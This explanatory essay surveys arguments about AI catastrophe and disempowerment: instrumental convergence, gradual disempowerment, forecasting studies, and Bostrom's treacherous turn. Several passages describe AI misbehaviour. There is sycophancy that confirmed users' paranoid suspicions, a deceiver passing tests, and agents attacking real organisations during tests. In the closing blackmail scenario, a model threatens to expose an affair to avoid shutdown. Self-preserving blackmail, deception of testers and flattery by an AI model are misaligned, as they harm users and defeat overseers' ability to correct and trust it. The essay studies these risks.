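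In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also starts from randomly chosen desires. He finds that rationality biases an agent with such desires towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and choosing what gives it more choices later. The second bias supports Bostrom, and the third resembles Turner's result. But Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

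A small calculation shows how weak such a bias can be. Suppose an agent values each of four outcomes at a random number between 0 and 1. It can choose the first outcome, choose the second, or toss a coin between the third and the fourth. The coin toss is worth the average of two numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single number, so it is the best option about 29 per cent of the time. Without any bias the figure would be 33 per cent, and a difference this small can't be used to predict what a particular agent will do.

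Nathaniel Sharadin raises a different problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that the main accounts do not support the dangerous conclusion. For example, whether the coffee robot promotes its goal by staying on depends on the alternative. Staying on makes coffee more likely than if the robot were off, but perhaps less likely than if it let a better robot take over.

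Gallow's criticism is strongest against the claim that almost any goal is dangerous, a claim that would justify predicting catastrophe without knowing an AI's goals. It matters less for the goals that companies actually give their agents. If a firm tells an agent to increase sales over the coming year, money, access and staying switched on are all obviously useful for that goal. Developers can also train the agent to accept shutdown, but people have to test real systems to find out how well that training will work, because it can't be learned from studying random goals.

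### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw the most pessimistic conclusion from this reasoning. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and calls for an international halt to such development.

This view starts from the gap between what developers reward and what a model learns to pursue. Its main comparison is with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet foods were rich in energy. People then invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might end up with a taste for something that only resembled helpfulness in training, and once it had more options, it could satisfy that taste better without people. Whatever such an AI wanted, energy and materials would help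 it get more, so acquiring them would be an instrumental goal, and people would be in the way. The AI would also be far more capable than people, so it would win a conflict with them.

People who hold this view argue that developers can't rely on learning from mistakes, because there will be only one chance. Developers can test their methods only on AI too weak to take over, and those methods then have to work the first time they are used on an AI that could.

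In his review, the philosopher William MacAskill criticised the comparison with evolution. Evolution had no foresight and could not inspect what it was making. Developers can test a model in many situations, look at its internals and change the training when they dislike what they see. The sweetener example therefore shows that training can go wrong, but gives little indication of how often it will. MacAskill also objected that an AI can be imperfectly aligned without being catastrophically so, just as most people have somewhat different goals from their neighbours but never try to kill them.

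Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, argued in her review that Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a sudden leap in ability, which it does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, there will be many systems between the harmless and the unstoppable, and developers can learn from each of them. This is the more damaging objection, because the book's case for near-certain death, rather than serious risk, depends on there being only one chance. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that even gradual progress has to pass a point at which an AI could first take over, and that an AI which understood its position might behave well until then. That is a reason to distrust the earlier evidence, but they would still have to show that it is worthless.

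## The view that people could lose control while every AI obeys

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if every AI did what its owner asked. They can therefore accept the service argument's main premise, that AI pursues the goals people give it, and still deny that people would stay in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, fear an AI that acts against its makers.

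Economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems have needed people. A landlord who depends on his tenants' rent will repair the roof even if he dislikes them. Similarly, firms have had to pay workers, and governments have had to keep taxpayers and soldiers reasonably content. This pressure is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI took over the work, the pressure would weaken without any machine disobeying anyone.

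### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. For over a century, about 60 per cent of the country's output has gone to pay for labour. People are therefore on both sides of most trades. A woman can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI, unlike earlier machines, to compete with people at nearly all mental work. A firm that kept its staff would then lose business to rivals that replaced theirs with AI, since a company can copy an AI system far faster than it can train an expert. People might also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the change. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages would not show that the danger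 had passed.

In the paper's milder outcome, people live well on investments or state benefits and the economy grows, but less and less of it responds to what they want. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

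### A state that lives on AI firms

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights, and contributed to the move from autocracy to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan. It also limited what rulers could do, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI that always obeyed its government would remove that limit.

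The effect on taxes is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a government has a budget of 100. It is considering two decisions. One is to let schools and clinics decay, which would lower people's earnings and spending by a tenth. The other is to give homes priority over data centres when electricity is short, which would lower AI firms' profits by a tenth. (The figures are invented, and tax revenue falls in proportion.)

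| Where the budget comes from | Revenue lost by neglecting schools and clinics | Revenue lost by putting homes first |
|---|---|---|
| 90 from people, 10 from AI firms | 9 | 1 |
| 10 from people, 90 from AI firms | 1 | 9 |

Neglecting people costs the government money in the first row and saves it money in the second. This can influence the budget even if nobody is corrupt. The finance ministry's AI could forecast the revenue from each decision honestly and correctly, as its minister asked, and the forecast would show more revenue from putting the data centres first. Citizens in the second row can still vote, so the government may put them first anyway, but it no longer has a financial reason to do so.

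The government could share its income from AI firms, perhaps generously. But people living on these payments would depend on the state, without the leverage they have when it relies on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a precedent from research on "rentier states", countries that live on income such as oil revenue. Where governments do not need to tax people, citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can use that income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

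Norway complicates this comparison because it has a great deal of oil and is a stable democracy. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that also compares AI to oil, contrasts Norway with the Congo. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove that good institutions alone saved Norway. For the same reason, it can't prove that resource wealth alone ruins a country. Norway also still taxes its people heavily, so it doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing them. Even the harshest oil state needs human police and officials, whereas a state with sufficiently capable AI might need very few. Oil states are therefore reasonable evidence that the pressure exists, but poor evidence of how strong it would be in a country run largely by AI.

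### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas, customs and art as spreading because people find them useful or attractive, or because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, even a harmful ideology has needed living followers, and one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AIs can write stories and arguments and pass them to each other, so in future an idea might spread without being good for anyone.

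Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1, then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and much of the spread came from people who found Sydney entertaining. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another through human culture, but it doesn't show that culture can continue without people.

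Human culture might even flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

### How one loss speeds up another

States regulate markets, and public opinion influences states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections, which might let a healthy system correct a failing one, can also do damage. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence lawmakers and the public. AI firms could likewise use their profits to argue for looser rules, replace more workers under those rules, and spend the added profits on further campaigns, while the workers they replaced would have less money to oppose them.

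Attempts to repair one system can also increase reliance on another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend more on its goodwill. If it protects the public from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what people read and watch. Giving voters more direct control over the state would help with both problems, but would make the state more vulnerable to any influence AI had on public opinion.

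This is the most original part of the paper and the least precise. It explains how the losses could make one another worse, but it doesn't estimate how strong the effects are or explain why the systems would not instead help one another stay healthy. It does establish that keeping people in control takes more than making each AI obedient. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, similarly places much of the remedy outside the AI systems, in how society adopts them and whether people can still meet their needs.

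### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already questioned whether an AI catastrophe must be a single event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the familiar kind "decisive", as when a superintelligent AI abruptly seizes control. In the "accumulative" kind, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

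Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Criminals have taken over networks of badly protected household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments struggling at home cannot organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

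The AI systems in Kasirzadeh's scenario don't need a will of their own, because people misuse some of them and others make mistakes. The scenario ends in a breakdown that everybody would notice, whereas in Kulveit's milder outcome the power stays on and the economy grows. The two outcomes would need different precautions, because backup power stations would make Kasirzadeh's blackout less deadly but wouldn't help voters whose government no longer needs them.

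Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both scenarios, says both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, societies would have more time to repair the damage between disruptions.

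### Owners and voters

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes by a critic of Kulveit's paper, accepts that people might stop earning wages but points out that they would still own companies, land and machines. If AIs earned nothing for themselves, all income would go to human owners. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. The critic expects a few people to gain great wealth and power, which is bad but doesn't disempower everybody. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

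This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it offers little comfort to someone who owns no shares, since most people would lose their influence either way.

Ownership can also become a formality. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how the government spends the money. A shareholder whose AI invests in companies run by other AIs could end up in a similar position, rich but with little say in what the companies do. The comparison is also partly reassuring, because English kings knew they were losing power, as when Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him.

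Property rights also depend on the state to enforce them, and the law could change to let AIs own things. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a coauthor of the paper expected the optimists' assumptions to fail first on AI rights.

A sceptic in the same discussion asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues for AI gods. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow danger gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues give no detailed account of how people in a democracy would end up starving without voters stepping in, and this is the weakest part of their case for the extreme outcome.

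The milder outcome is harder to rule out. Strikes and tax revolts work while the economy needs people, and protests work while the police might refuse to break them up. Voters would therefore have the most power early on, when life may be getting better and they have little reason to use it, and they might have lost it by the time they need it. Harms that build up across many products are also hard to trace, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede about social media.

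Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure the change while it is small, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and the proportion of major corporate decisions AI makes. They also suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gave up the profits could fall behind countries that kept them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

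### Whether an obedient AI would warn its owner

The critic's other main argument is that people's AIs would warn them of the problem. A president or company head with a truthful, superhumanly capable AI adviser would learn that the present course led to disaster. Only a few countries and companies would be leading in AI, so their heads could agree to change course.

One commenter in the *Gradual Disempowerment* discussion answers with a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI that satisfies people's preferences does not give them wisdom they lack. If someone doesn't want to question a cherished belief, or to give up profit this year for safety in twenty years, an AI can respect those wishes. Developers could instead train AI to confront people with unwelcome truths, but it would no longer be doing what its users asked, and the developers would be deciding which truths mattered.

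*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also contains a good version of the case it argues against. In this version, about twenty leading developers compete for customers, and each customer gets the AI they choose. Customers come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some people still want truthful AI, but the others take the minority's warnings as an attack, and the minority shrinks.

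People also disagree about whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss. The critic thinks it could be a grave mistake not to let well-aligned AI decide, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. That view is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about results. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss if people can no longer direct resources towards goals they choose, even if living standards hold up.

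A related dispute in the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is whether "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem. One side says it would, and the other says nobody would know what to do even if the technical work succeeded. Corrigibility would let people change course, but they would still have to want to.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

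Researchers can partly check whether people want an AI that contradicts them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and two of their coauthors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Sharma and colleagues call a conversation disempowering if it moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. If a woman is deciding whether to support building on forest land, for example, a chatbot could tell her wrongly that the land is scrub, pressure her into caring less about nature, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position. Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so they mostly measured the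 potential for such effects. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million) and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent (about 270). These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

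Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. In some of the worst cases, Claude told people who believed they were being followed that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word. Some users later regretted this and wrote "it wasn't me".

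Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average. Conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs also got a higher share, but those in which people had acted against their values got a lower one. People seem to object once they regret something, but someone who believes a falsehood has no reason to complain. Disempowering potential became more common over the period, particularly from about June 2025. The researchers could not tell why, though different kinds of people may have begun leaving ratings.

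These findings weaken the argument that AI would warn its owners, because they show a chatbot agreeing with people when it should have contradicted them, and people liking it. They are much weaker evidence about whether states and economies will stop needing people, since bad relationship advice doesn't change where a government gets its revenue. The link Sharma and colleagues suggest is that people working with AI could outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well, but they did not measure this.

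The researchers did test whether training rewards disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into giving such answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and let a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like, pick the best. The answers it picked were disempowering about as often as Claude's answers overall. Training Claude with such a model would probably not make it much more disempowering, at least on prompts like these, but it would not stop Claude from giving disempowering answers either.

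## Whether the record of existing AI is evidence about more capable AI

Kurzweil's many-AIs argument depends on existing AIs having been harmless and on more capable ones being harmless too. Existing AIs have not been entirely harmless, although none of the older failures looked like an attempt to take over.

### Harm by narrow systems

On 6 May 2010, American share prices dropped by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast, in what is now called the Flash Crash. That autumn the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced it to a program selling about $4.1 billion of stock-market futures. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' high-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. That raised the volume, so the first program sold faster, although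 few real buyers were left. An automatic five-second pause in trading at the exchange stopped the cycle.

Economists still argue about the causes, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day. But each program followed its owner's rule, and the fall came partly from how the programs reacted to one another, without any of them having to malfunction.

The Epic sepsis predictor that Narayanan and Kapoor cite failed much less visibly. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in American hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the tool against 38,455 hospital stays. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, the tool missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases. It raised alerts for 18 per cent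 of stays, or nearly 7,000, and only 843 of these, about one in eight, were sepsis cases.

Those figures measure missed warnings, not deaths, because doctors may have spotted many of the cases themselves. They also depend on what counts as sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, one of the researchers says Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis, because it used a different definition based on billing codes. He considers that definition too imprecise to help patients.

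Epic released a rebuilt version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found it better than the original at every site. But when they set it to catch 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the study that criticised it.

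The evidence on social media feeds is harder to interpret. Feed algorithms choose posts largely by predicting what a user will click on or share, and critics blame them for spreading political hatred. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and beliefs in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give thousands of consenting users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent less time on Facebook and Instagram, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Other researchers later objected that Meta had taken emergency measures against unreliable news during the experiment, so its usual algorithm may have been worse than the one used for comparison.

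Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues got a different result on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in about 1,250 people's feeds for ten days. Seeing fewer such posts had a small but real effect, making people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. We can't tell from either experiment what happens when a whole country uses such feeds for fifteen years.

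None of these systems took control of anything, or could have, so their failures do not contradict Kurzweil's narrow claim that no AI has enslaved anyone. They do show that AI can hurt people without wanting anything, and that the harm may take years to discover. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and the Michigan study appeared in 2021. A record will look cleaner than it is if nobody checks for harm. The cases also give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because people found the faults and corrected several of them.

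### What a billion clean trials can prove

For takeover, the count of failures so far is zero. How much comfort that gives depends on how many separate trials there have been.

Suppose *n* systems each have the same small chance *p* of taking over, and that they are independent, meaning that what one does tells nobody anything about the others. The chance that none of them takes over is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record became surprising, with a chance below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

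*p* ≈ 3/*n*

for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With a billion systems, the upper limit on *p* is three in a billion.

If the true rate of takeovers were three per billion AI systems, the risk from any one system would be tiny, but people will build billions more. The next billion would produce three takeovers on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. The record gives no reason to expect this. But even one takeover would be too many, and a billion systems without one can't rule out a takeover among the next billion.

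The systems are also far from independent, because so many of them run on a few trained models. Suppose that the billion are copies of ten models, and that a dangerous flaw in a model would show up in all its copies or in none. Then there have been only ten trials. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent for each model. (The shortcut 3/*n* would give 30 per cent, because it is accurate only when *n* is large.)

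Ten may be too low, since one model can behave differently in different places. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that when outsiders tested Epic's first model, its scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The score measures how often the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without, so guessing would score 0.5. Each new hospital was therefore partly a new trial, even though the model was the same.

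When survey statisticians question *n* pupils from one school and the answers have a correlation of *r*, they count them as about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers. As a rough application to AI, a hundred million copies of a model with a correlation of only 0.01 would count as about 100 independent trials. Ten such models would count as about 1,000, which puts the limit near 0.3 per cent. Adding another hundred million copies of each would barely change it.

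### Danger that begins at a certain level of ability

These calculations assume that future systems have the same chance of failing as past ones. A takeover might need abilities that few or no systems have had so far. If so, the harmless record of past systems would not show that more capable ones will be safe.

If only one of the ten models was capable enough to be dangerous, there has been one relevant trial, and the same formula gives a limit of 95 per cent. If none was, the formula gives no limit. Most of the billions of AIs Kurzweil counts are spam filters and route planners, and counting more of them doesn't lower the limit.

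*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests describing this kind of ignorance with two figures. Suppose a die has a star on one face, two blank faces, and three faces that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but could be as high as four in six. CSET calls the lower figure belief and the higher one plausibility, and argues that people who make decisions about AI need both. For a takeover by a system more capable than any yet built, the clean record of existing AI helps to keep belief low, but does little to lower plausibility.

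The record is more informative if an AI too weak to take over might still try, and fail in a way that people noticed. Years without such attempts by increasingly capable systems would then be evidence that the next system is safe too. Collier's objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, that developers can learn from intermediate systems, relies on a similar assumption.

### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained why a weak AI with dangerous aims might not act on them. Its developers would retrain it or switch it off if it misbehaved, but trust it with more if it cooperated. Behaving well would therefore be the best way to achieve its aims while it was weak. It would stop behaving well once people could no longer do anything about it, a change Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

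Bostrom also described how a good record could mislead people. In his story, early self-driving cars and military robots cause accidents, and the accidents become rarer as the machines get smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Those who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, and industries have grown up around the technology. Developers then test a much more capable AI in a sealed environment. It behaves perfectly, so they let it out.

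A treacherous turn can happen without any pretence. Bostrom imagines an AI whose aim is to please the person paying for its project. At first it can do this only by being useful, but much later it becomes able to put electrodes in the person's brain, which would please them far more reliably. A test for dishonesty before then would detect nothing, because the AI was not concealing a plan.

An AI with bad aims may do better to act early than to wait, however. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI would have a 1 per cent chance of success if it acted now and a 60 per cent chance in five years. If there is an even chance that its aims survive until then, waiting gives it a 30 per cent chance, and it will wait. But developers retrain their models often and replace them within a year or two. If its aims have only a 1 per cent chance of surviving, waiting gives it a 0.6 per cent chance,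 and acting now is better. Frequent retraining and replacement therefore give such an AI a reason to act early, when it is likely to be caught, unless it expects a successor with the same aims.

Bostrom's suspicion that an AI may behave well only to bide its time applies only to a system that understands that people are watching it and can plan around them. A spam filter does neither, and the same is true of the billions of other narrow AIs. Their good behaviour is genuine, but it is evidence only about narrow systems. The suspicion is reasonable to consider for the most capable general-purpose models, and the question is how much a test that finds no bad behaviour should reduce it.

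### How far a clean test should lower suspicion

Suppose testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is a deceiver, and that a deceiver would pass their tests 95 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 would be honest and 100 would be deceivers. If all the honest systems pass, along with 95 of the deceivers, then about 9.5 per cent of the 995 that pass are deceivers, so passing the tests lowers the chance that a system is a deceiver by about half a percentage point.

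A better test, which deceivers passed only half the time, would lower suspicion more, to about 5 per cent. In the original test, if honest systems also failed 5 per cent of the time by accident, they would be as likely to pass as deceptive ones, so a pass would leave suspicion at exactly 10 per cent.

Repeating the test helps only if each repetition gives a new chance of catching a deceptive system. A deceptive system with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of 100 independent tests has about a 0.6 per cent chance of passing them all, and if a system does pass them all, suspicion that it is deceptive falls below 0.1 per cent. But a system that can recognise one test can probably recognise the next, so later passes would add little evidence beyond the first.

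A sceptic can reply that this makes the theory untestable. If bad behaviour shows that an AI is dangerous, and good behaviour shows that it may be hiding something, no behaviour could ever count in the AI's favour. The arithmetic supports part of this complaint. If a deceiver were certain to pass, a clean record would neither confirm nor refute the theory. Suspicion that started at 10 per cent would stay there, and someone who started at 0.1 per cent could stay there with equal justification. The starting figure has to come from somewhere else, such as the arguments about training and instrumental goals.

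An employer could have the same suspicion about a loyal bookkeeper, but most don't, because they know roughly how often bookkeepers steal and how often they get caught. Nobody has such figures for AI, but researchers can collect some.

The theory does predict that some systems, neither too simple to deceive anyone nor too clever to catch, will try to deceive people and do it badly. If developers kept building more capable systems and sensitive tests never found one that did this, the theory would lose much of its support. The misbehaviour that researchers and companies have observed since 2024 bears directly on this prediction.

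Researchers can also measure how good their tests are by training a model to pursue a hidden aim and checking whether the tests find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They asked four teams, who did not know the aim, to investigate the model. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or its training data, did not. Evidence of this kind could replace the invented 95 per cent with a measured figure, although an aim that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. The result also suggests that examining a model's internals and training can reveal aims that are not apparent from its behaviour.

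### Sceptics and worried experts

Another way to make the dispute testable is to have both sides say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran such an exercise in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

They deliberately recruited 22 people who disagreed. Nine of the eleven sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and the other two were specialists. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the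 median worried participant spent 31.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI that enslaved a billion people and kept the economy running would not have counted.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited growing attention from governments and the public, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

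Such small shifts in belief are not especially unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about a third of scholars who had worked with an opponent in this way said that beliefs had shifted, though many others said the answer was complicated.

Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer to agreement. They and the participants produced about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. The most useful question asked whether METR, an organisation that tests leading models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The table gives the forecasts of two participants near the middle of the range, identified by the pseudonyms used in the report.

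| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | At the time | If testers find these abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, a sceptic | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.2% |
| Yael, a worried participant | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

A finding would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried while Blake's worry would hardly increase. But both thought that no finding was more likely, and that would bring them closer. Weighting the two outcomes by their likelihood, the researchers expected the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a fall of roughly 5 per cent.

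Blake's view was unusually hard to change. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1 to 1 per cent after such a finding, but thought the finding had only a 1 per cent chance of happening. The median worried participant would have gone from 25 to about 23 per cent if testers found nothing by 2030, after more than seven further years. The same clean results could hardly have lowered the sceptics' estimates, which were already very low.

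The sceptics did not rely on Kurzweil's inference either. Their main reasons were that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, and that people would probably solve the problems as they came up. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments without real examples. Many of them expected AI to become very powerful, but later than the worried group did. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of a severe outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of the dispute was therefore about how long the present record would last.

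### How the forecasts have fared

Most of the study's near-term questions, including the one about METR, run until 2030, so nobody can score them properly yet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the METR question requires a formal conclusion that models have all three abilities.

The question of whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous open mathematical problems by 2030, including the Millennium Prize problems, may be closer to an answer. The median sceptic gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median worried participant 10 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the prizes, and The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that a large batch of further results followed in October. A panel would still have to judge whether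 this meets the question's terms. Even a clear yes would do little to settle the dispute about danger. The median sceptic's estimate of the danger would be 0.12 per cent after a solution and 0.10 per cent without one, and the median worried participant would be slightly less worried after a solution.

An earlier tournament gives a better idea of each side's accuracy, though with a larger and different group of people. In 2022, the same institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, including some of the sceptics in the later study. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers, on subjects from renewable energy to bioweapons. In the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*,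 superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall.

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists predicted 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, which summarises research on AI risk, the superforecasters had given the AI advances that happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for the specialists.

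The sceptics in the 2023 study relied partly on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. If AI becomes dangerously capable sooner than they expected, the years of harmless behaviour by weaker systems will also stop being relevant sooner. Still, being wrong about a mathematics competition doesn't make someone wrong about extinction, and the specialists' better guesses about speed don't prove that their fears are right.

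## Whether AI systems stay within the tasks people give them

According to the service argument, an AI system pursues only the goals people intend for it. Researchers have tested this by putting leading models into staged scenarios. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies and a British government institute found that AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests.

An AI that oversteps its task may be seeking power or survival as an end in itself, in which case the service argument is wrong about that AI. It may instead be pursuing its task by means its users would have forbidden. Domingos could still say that such an AI has no will of its own, but it does things nobody intended. Or people may have told it something false or forgotten to state a rule. The fault is then theirs, but this only partly defends the argument, which relies on people to set the goals and check the results.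 More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case.

### The blackmail test

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments in which models could read the emails of a fictional company. Thorstad (2026) describes the best-known scenario in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The emails revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

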